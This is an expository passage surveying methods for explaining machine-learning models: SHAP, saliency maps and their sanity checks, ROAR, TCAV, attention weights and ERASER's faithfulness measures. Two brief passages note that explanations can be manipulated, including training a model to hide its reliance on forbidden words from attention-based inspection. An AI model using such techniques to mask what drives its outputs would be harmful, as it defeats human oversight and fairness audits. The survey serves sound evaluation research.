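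Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP's scores with people's judgments about models simple enough to describe in words. In one story, three men earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. They scored five, four and zero, so the group earned $5, which participants divided among them. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The most common answers among 52 participants agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods tested. The participants knew the whole model, so they were in a better position to judge than most users. But people who divide money among three men may be thinking about fairness, which has little to do with how a computer reached a prediction.

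### What it means for a feature to be missing

The theorem takes the payoffs as given, but a model usually can't make a prediction with an input left blank, so someone has to decide what to put in place of a missing feature.

In the loan example, suppose the model predicts 0.9 for a high income with low debt, 0.4 for a high income with high debt, 0.5 for a low income with low debt, and 0.2 for a low income with high debt. The payoffs above then come from replacing each missing figure with the one for a reference applicant who has a low income and high debt. Suppose also that the bank has records of 100 past applicants, of whom 40 have a high income and low debt, 40 have a low income and high debt, and 10 have each of the other two combinations. The table shows the results of four ways to replace missing figures.

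| Source of the missing figures | Payoff: none known | Payoff: income only | Payoff: debt only | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reference applicant with low income and high debt | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A reference applicant with high income and high debt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All 100 past applicants, averaged | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
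| Past applicants who share the known figure, averaged | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.175 | 0.195 |

Every row satisfies the three conditions, yet income can appear to matter nearly as much as debt or not at all. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the method in the last row, which statisticians call a conditional expectation. They suggested approximating it by treating the features as independent, which gives the row above. When features are related, as income and debt are here, the approximation and the definition give different scores.

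Averaging over all past applicants creates combinations that rarely occur, such as a high income with high debt, and the model may predict badly for them. Averaging over similar applicants avoids this but can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. If the bank switched to a model that used only debt, predicting 0.9 when debt is low and 0.2 when it is high, this method would still give income a score of 0.105, because in these records a high income usually goes with low debt. The other three methods would give income a score of zero.

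Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found this problem in an experiment in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. They trained a model that used only three of the ten features in data on 442 diabetes patients, but the conditional method also gave scores to the other seven. They warned that someone checking a model for fairness might wrongly conclude that it used a forbidden feature. They preferred a single reference case and proved a uniqueness result for that version, but someone must still choose the reference. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that if the reference is an average person, anyone of average height gets a score of zero for height.

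The scores also depend on which of the model's outputs is being explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) showed that explaining one model's probabilities, log odds or yes-or-no decisions can produce scores with different signs and a different most important feature. If the bank approves applicants whose predicted probability is at least 0.6, neither feature alone is enough for approval with the payoffs in the table's first row. Income and debt therefore score 0.5 each for the decision, although debt scored higher for the probability.

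*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argued that the game-theoretic problem Shapley values solve does not match the purposes for which people use the scores. This seems right, because a loan model always receives every input, whereas a player can stay out of a game. The model's prediction without a given input is undefined until someone chooses a substitute for that input.

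### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what happens when people use several methods to explain the same prediction. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods, and 21 had often seen the explanations disagree. Nearly all thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They cared whether the methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction.

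The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which a prediction changes as a feature changes slightly, and a saliency map shows these scores drawn over an image. The researchers measured agreement by the share of top features that two methods had in common, the share that both put in the same position, and how closely the full rankings matched.

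Agreement between the methods varied greatly. For a neural network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by subject, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs divided into large segments, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings.

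The methods shared more of their top five features on the defendant data, but this is less reassuring than it looks because that data had only seven features. Two random choices of five of the seven would have more than three in common on average.

Another 25 people, about half of them from universities, saw pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendant data and said which they would rely on. When participants thought the explanations disagreed, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was available and a method called Gradient × Input only 7.0% of the time. In about a third of cases they gave reasons such as a method's theory or how recent its paper was. In another third they said that one explanation matched their intuition better, a criterion that favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

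Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed using a measure such as fidelity. In this small sample, neither of the original standards seemed to guide people's choices. Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that people can manipulate such explanations, for example to make a biased model look fair.

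Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature, while a Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between the model's output and a reference value. But users see two rankings of "important" features and don't know that the rankings measure different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that their explanations agree more. This would make the explanations easier to use, but two methods can still both be misleading when they agree.

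### What the scores cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proved that two common ways of reading a feature's score are unreliable. People often read a positive score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the prediction, and a score of zero as a sign that the feature has no effect. Been Kim, who had helped to found the community's workshops, was a co-author.

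Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline, which may be a whole dataset or a single reference case. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

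Suppose a model whose only feature is income predicts a 0.6 probability of repayment for someone who earns £30,000, and its average prediction is 0.5. Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.1, the difference between the two. Because the score depends only on those two numbers, it would be the same whether the prediction rose or fell as income increased from £30,000. Changing the model's predictions only for the very rich would also change the score, because it would change the average. The proof extends this to many features by building models in which the features don't interact.

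Suppose a user must say from the scores alone whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Let specificity be the probability that the user correctly answers "raises" and sensitivity the probability that the user correctly answers "lowers", each for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem says that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same holds for other questions about the model's behavior near the case, such as whether the model responds to the feature at all.

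The theorem has two main conditions. The feature must vary continuously, with some of the baseline data lying outside the neighbourhood in question. The possible models must also be varied enough to include ones that behave in either way near the case and are piecewise linear elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of moderate size meet. Under the theorem, some SHAP scores may still be accurate, but without further knowledge of the model or how it was trained, a user cannot know that the scores are better than a guess for these questions.

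Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the scores were more reliable on real models than in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the effect on the prediction with the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and gradient methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

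They also criticised a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which had taken Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. That inference is unsafe because the effects of a rule that helps in some combinations and harms in others can average out to zero. However, the theorem does not strictly cover this case if each rule is either in or out, because it assumes features with more than a few possible values.

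Some methods still work despite the theorem. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and gradients correctly show the effect of a sufficiently small change. A user can also skip the scores and query the model repeatedly. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms. This becomes impractical when many features may act together, because the number of queries grows exponentially. But for a simple question, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant, the bank can enter the higher income and check whether the result improves.

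Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extended these limits in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might behave. They showed that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, and that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. The methods become informative for simpler models, such as trees of limited depth or functions that cannot change direction sharply. A user therefore needs to know something about the model already to learn more from these explanations.

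*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The core of the proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified, is four lines long. The proof starts from Breiman's observation that equally good models can rely on different features. If a bank retrains its model and gets one that relies on debt instead of income, a faithful ranking has to change and so cannot be stable.

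### Stating the question and checking the answer

One response to these results is to state exactly what people should learn from a score. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) compared explanations to statistics such as an average, which is useful because people know what it measures and what it leaves out. They complained that papers on explanation rarely discuss how their scores relate to questions people actually have.

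In the loan example, the question "How important was income?" has at least four answers in the table. The bank could instead ask how far the prediction would fall if the applicant had the reference applicant's low income but kept their own debt. The answer is 0.4, and anyone who can run the model can check it.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, similarly argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions along with the scores. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, goes further and argues that every explanation should answer one of six causal questions, such as why the decision would have differed if the input had been different. An answer would count as correct if it matched the true causal model of the system. This standard works well for questions about the bank's model, since the bank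 can change any input and watch the result. It is much harder to apply to questions about the world, such as whether a higher income makes people more likely to repay, because nobody has the true causal model.

Other researchers built benchmarks with known answers. They generated data from a formula, so they knew which features mattered, and checked whether an explanation found them. But a trained model may not follow the formula. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) took its correct scores from the formulas that generated its artificial data, but the trained models misclassified about 8% to 16% of test cases. It scored explanations only for cases the model got right, but a model can reach the right answer using the wrong features. An explanation that correctly identified those features would then score worse.

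*XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this by pairing artificial data with handmade models, so the researchers know how the models themselves work. According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), most earlier benchmarks for tabular data either defined the right answer independently of the model or worked only for particular explanation methods.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes known-answer tests by Riccardo Guidotti in which explanation methods missed relevant features and gave others the wrong weight. Such tests are most convincing when the right answer is beyond dispute, as when a method gives credit to a feature that the model never uses. They are less conclusive when features interact. The table contains four different pairs of scores for the two-feature loan model,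 even though every prediction of that model is known.

Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) reviewed 15 surveys in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* and found no accepted threshold that a method must meet on any measure of explanation quality. A benchmark can therefore show that one method is better than another without showing that either is good enough for a bank or a hospital to use.

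Feature attribution remains common despite these problems. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that it was the subject of 18% of 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 24 of whom had used feature attribution. Those 24 had used 16 different techniques between them.

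## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model, 2017–2023

Anyone can check an explanation of the two-feature loan model by entering different numbers. This is harder with an image classifier, which takes thousands of pixels at once, and for several years researchers judged explanations of its predictions mostly by looking at them. Starting in 2017, they altered the model or its input and checked whether the explanation changed when it should.

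### Judging saliency maps by eye

The simplest saliency maps are pictures of the gradient. An image classifier gives every possible label a score, and for an image x and the score S of one label, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

A gradient saliency map assigns each pixel a number, the rate at which the score for a class such as "bird" would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A program can compute all the numbers in one backward pass through the network, similar to the one used to adjust the weights during training. The program often ignores minus signs and draws large numbers as bright dots. For a weighted sum of two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map is the two weights.

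Gradient maps of large networks tend to look speckled, and researchers invented several alternatives, some of which give much cleaner pictures. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Guided Backprop sets negative values to zero as the calculation passes back through the network. GradCAM highlights broad regions instead of single pixels, using the last of the network's convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backprop maps together.

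Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues observed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that visual appeal often guided the design of these methods. Researchers had no obvious alternative, because nobody had a list of the pixels a network used. But someone looking at a map of a bird photograph will probably approve of it if it highlights the bird, which is a mistake if the network used something else. A correct map for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would have highlighted the background.

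### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Been Kim and colleagues reasoned that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the map. They tested this in two ways.

In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared the new map with the original after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others unchanged. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of the wrong labels. Such a network has only memorised its examples, and on new images it does no better than guessing. They ran the first test on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and both tests on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing.

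The gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Backprop also still highlighted most of the digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels.

The results for Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input depended on whether the comparison took account of plus and minus signs. When it did, the similarity between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps remained similar when signs were ignored, and a viewer could still make out the bird after several rounds of randomisation. Someone relying on the picture could therefore mistake a randomised network's map for a working network's map.

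Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no trained model, yet from a photograph of a bird it draws a recognisable bird. Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show how a saliency method can end up doing the same. The network slides one filter of 3 × 3 weights across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

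∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

where the sum runs over the nine positions around the pixel, wₖₗ are the filter's weights, and a is 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 where it is not. In a patch of plain sky, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At the edge of a wing some of the nine results switch on or off, and the gradient changes. The outline of the wing therefore appears in the map even if the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues thought that something similar might happen in deeper networks.

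Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the image, so the image's own shapes appear in the map. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero and always score zero, so the map looks like the digit even when the gradients are noise.

### Shifting the input

A map can also change when it should stay the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks that recognise handwritten digits and always give the same answer. In the first, pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white. In the second, they run from −1 to 0. The second network has the same weights w and differs only in the constants b of its first layer, which cancel the shift m:

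b₂ = b₁ − w·m, so w·(x + m) + b₂ = w·x + b₁

The shift doesn't change any prediction, so the researchers argued that it shouldn't change the explanation either. The gradient and Guided Backprop gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient × Input gave different maps, because a black pixel has the value 0 in the first network's input and −1 in the second's.

Integrated Gradients produced the same map for both networks when the reference input was a black image, but different maps when the reference was all zeros. An all-zero image is black in the first network and white in the second, so the method compared the digit with a different image in each. Choosing a reference applicant to explain a refused loan poses the same difficulty. A user who leaves the reference at zero may not realise which comparison the map is based on.

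The researchers then used a checkerboard pattern as the shift. The pattern did not affect the predictions, but it appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps with every reference they tried. Someone who controls how a system prepares its inputs could therefore plant a misleading explanation without changing the system's accuracy.

Guided Backprop passed the original shift test but failed Adebayo's tests. An edge detector would also have passed the shift test, since darkening every pixel by the same amount leaves the edges where they were. So a method can be stable simply because it depends little on the model.

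### Removing pixels and training again

One way to test a saliency map is to remove the pixels it marks as important and measure how much the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall simply because the network has never seen images with grey holes in them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ImageNet test images correctly. When they removed 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information.

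They therefore proposed a test named ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use a saliency method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If a ranking is good, removing its top features takes away what the new network needs, so lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. To test this, the researchers made artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held up until the 12 uninformative features had been removed.

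They then tested 18 versions of saliency methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each set of altered images. The table gives some of the accuracies with 90% of the pixels removed.

| How the pixels were ranked | ImageNet | Food | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
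| Gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

The three basic methods did worse than picking pixels at random, and worse than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad, which people often prefer because its maps look less noisy, did not help. VarGrad did far better. It adds noise to 15 copies of the image and scores each pixel by how much its gradient varies among them. A version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did about as well. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two worked so well, although they noticed that both tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels.

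ROAR does not quite measure faithfulness, because it tests a retrained network rather than the one the map explains. Suppose the original network recognised a bird only by its beak. A faithful map would highlight the beak, but a network retrained on images without the beak could learn to use the feathers and lose little accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the networks differ and that redundant information can hide the effect of a removal, which is one reason they tried several levels of removal.

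Later work found other problems with ROAR. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels. If a map marks a bird precisely, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can still recognise, so a precise map could get a poor score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test favours blurry maps. ROAR's results are good evidence that the basic methods do not find the pixels a classifier most needs, but weaker evidence that VarGrad shows how the original network made its decisions.

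### What a pass or a failure shows

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised a similar doubt about the randomisation tests in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argued that a map may stay the same after randomisation because of the task, even when the method is working. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. If a random network responds to the digit at all, correct maps of the random and trained networks will both highlight it.

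They proposed comparing the maps over several tasks t that might use the same image x:

Λ(x) = Σ [E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Adebayo's test, which compares explanations of a trained network with those of a random one, covers only the usual task. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image held two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop passed this test, highlighting both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed a test on images of a digit beside a shape, where one network had to name the digit and another the shape.

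These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backprop always ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld presented their results as example pictures, without a numerical score. Their work also doesn't make Guided Backprop safe for ordinary photographs. If its map of a trained network looks like its map of a random one, an engineer can't use it to find out what training did, whatever the reason for the resemblance.

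Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the amount of change to rank methods. Adebayo's similarity measures included one, SSIM, that contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to its minimum. A method that draws random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. This may partly explain why gradient maps, which are noisy, do so well.

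Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the upper layers can't use it, whether trained or randomised, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of such a network, its output scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have barely changed.

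Binder and his co-authors looked for such problems because of an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They blurred the regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided Backprop did clearly better than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than them in the randomisation test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that Binder and four of his co-authors had helped to invent, also did better than those three. They had an interest in the outcome, but their mathematical point about noise doesn't depend on it. They acknowledged that blurring creates unnatural images and that a different way of altering the photographs would give different results.

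Binder and colleagues still accepted the basic idea and recommended using randomisation as a yes-or-no test. This seems right, because a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, and useless noise computed from the weights would pass too. A failure is a reason not to use the method to find faults in that kind of model, although the task or the network's design may have caused it. The result can also depend on how the maps are compared. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who helped to invent Integrated Gradients, found that it passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions.

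Researchers still use the test and sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new image classifier, found that the maps bore little similarity to the originals after the weights were randomised, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but they could still highlight the wrong regions.

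### Testing concepts instead of pixels

Even a correct saliency map for a picture of a zebra can highlight the animal's flank without showing whether the network responded to the stripes, the colour or the shape. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed letting the user choose a concept, such as "striped", and measuring how the network's predictions respond to it. They called the method testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

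The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the numbers that the units of one chosen layer l produce. It trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept's vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

For each zebra photograph x, the program calculates how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

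S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations in layer l, and h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If moving the activations towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 80 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8.

Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector, so the researchers typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random pictures. They kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed "dotted", which had scored high for the zebra class.

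In two widely used networks, TCAV found that the concept "red" mattered for classifying fire engines and "striped" for zebras. It also found that "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a task where they roughly knew the right answer. They took pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. The caption was always correct in one training set and less reliable in others. A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both. To find out which, the researchers removed the captions and measured how far accuracy fell. For taxis, the networks relied more on the picture, however reliable the captions were. For cucumbers, their reliance on each varied with the training set. The TCAV scores closely followed both results.

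They then showed saliency maps of two of these networks to 50 people, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants were correct 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

In one example, a network graded diabetic eye damage and often mistook mild cases for the next grade up. TCAV showed that the network gave weight to a type of aneurysm more typical of that higher grade. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight when grading mild cases.

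TCAV is useful for testing concepts people have already thought of, but it won't find the snow behind the wolves unless someone suspects the snow and collects pictures of it. The pictures may also contain features the user didn't intend to include. When the researchers used photographs of chief executives as a concept, the striped images closest to it were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits. The TCAV score measures how often a concept has a positive effect, not how large the effect is. A concept that slightly raised the model's zebra output for every zebra image would get the maximum score of 1.

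### Is attention an explanation?

Models that process text seemed to offer an explanation without any extra method. Many of them use attention, a component that assigns a weight αₜ to each word t. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The model turns each word into a list of numbers hₜ and makes its prediction from the weighted average

h = Σ αₜhₜ

Researchers often used attention weights to explain a model's predictions. If a model rated a film review negative and most of the attention weight was on "waste", they would present that word as the reason.

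In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested models for classifying text, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main models read the text in both directions before applying attention, so the numbers representing each word also depend on the words around it.

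They first compared attention with the gradient and with the effect of deleting one word at a time, and found weak agreement. On a set of long film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient averaged 0.37, which means the two put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order. In a simpler model that treats each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from mixing the words together before weighting them, since a high weight on "waste" may then reflect information from the whole sentence.

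Jain and Wallace next kept the rest of the model fixed and shuffled the weights among the words. The prediction often barely changed. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the model scored the review 0.01, or very negative, with both. There were exceptions, such as when a model detected diabetes in hospital notes. Changing the weights then usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were enough to indicate the diagnosis.

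They acknowledged that gradients and deletions do not give the truth about a model either, and that a prediction may have more than one good explanation. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights of trained models and reached the slightly milder conclusion that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of parts of the input but is not a fail-safe guide.

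In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlations convincing but objected to the altered weights. A model computes its attention weights with a component that is trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and chose new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any real model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one.

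They proposed four tests and tried them on models that classify text:

- Giving every word the same weight. If the model does just as well, its attention weights can't explain much. On two sets of news stories, performance hardly changed (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them, where 1 is perfect), so they dropped those sets.
- Training the same model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies anyway. On short film reviews it was fairly stable. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes Jain and Wallace's altered weights for those patients less surprising.
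- Giving the weights to a simpler model that looks at each word separately, to see whether they help it.
- Training a whole new model to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible.

The last test partly succeeded. On long film reviews, the new model performed as well as the original (0.906 against 0.902), while its attention weights differed by 0.405 on a scale from 0 to 0.69. The changes were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each text separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave both sets of weights to the simpler model. The table shows its scores, where 1 is perfect.

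| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped the simple model more than the altered ones did on every task except anaemia, where the two were level. They therefore contain information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the original model relied on those words. A textbook's list of symptoms might also help the simple model without explaining anything about the original model.

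The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that people can't safely read attention weights as the reason for a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are not arbitrary, but also confirmed that models with different attention can make the same predictions. They concluded that attention's status as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" should be cautious.

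A model can also be deliberately trained to produce misleading attention weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a method, by Pruthi and colleagues, for training a model to put little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them. A company could use it to hide that a hiring model responds to gender. The question in the paper's title is why people use attention for explanation when they have saliency methods, though saliency methods have also failed tests.

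Some researchers still use attention to explain predictions, but more carefully. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case, and uses the sentences with the most attention weight as the explanation. The paper cites the dispute over attention and supports the explanation by deleting those sentences and checking whether the prediction changes.

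### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg made faithfulness a standard that researchers must test separately from plausibility, and they asked authors to state which of the two they were evaluating. They advised against scoring faithfulness by comparison with correct answers that people supplied, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should reveal the model's bad reasons. Explanations built into a model need the same testing, including attention, which researchers had treated as a built-in explanation.

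They found that existing tests rested on three assumptions, which authors seldom stated:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with a newly trained model relies on this.
- A model makes similar decisions about similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Jain and Wallace's altered weights rely mainly on this.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Tests that delete words or pixels rely on this.

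Jacovi and Goldberg set out the three assumptions without defending them, and all three can fail. Rudin's example of a surrogate that uses race shows that two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. In the phrase "not good", neither word contributes independently.

They also thought that researchers were wasting effort by repeatedly proving methods unfaithful. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it leaves something out, and anyone who searches long enough will find an input where it is wrong. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a group of inputs. A method might be reliable enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. They left open how to measure faithfulness and what score would be good enough.

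### Deleting the chosen words

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) introduced measures that rate explanations on a scale rather than as pass or fail. It contains seven sets of texts, including film reviews, encyclopedia passages and reports of clinical trials, in which people have marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. These marked passages are called rationales. A model makes a prediction and selects its own rationale, which researchers can score in two ways.

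Comparing the model's selection with the human one measures plausibility. To measure faithfulness, ERASER ignores the human selection and changes the text. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction after reading the full text x, and let r be the words it selected. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

An explanation that reflects the model should score high on comprehensiveness, because removing the words that mattered should lower the model's confidence, and low on sufficiency, because those words alone should be enough for the prediction.

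Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. Without the selected words the probability is 0.35, and with only those words it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The selected words account for much of the prediction and are nearly enough to produce it on their own.

A selection can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful" and the model selects only "terrible", that word may be sufficient, but deleting it changes the prediction little because "awful" remains, so comprehensiveness is low. Selecting the entire review gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 but explains nothing, so the scores mean little without the length of the selection. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their measures were the best, and described how to measure faithfulness as an open question.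 Researchers later applied related tests to the written reasoning of language models and to sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into separate features.

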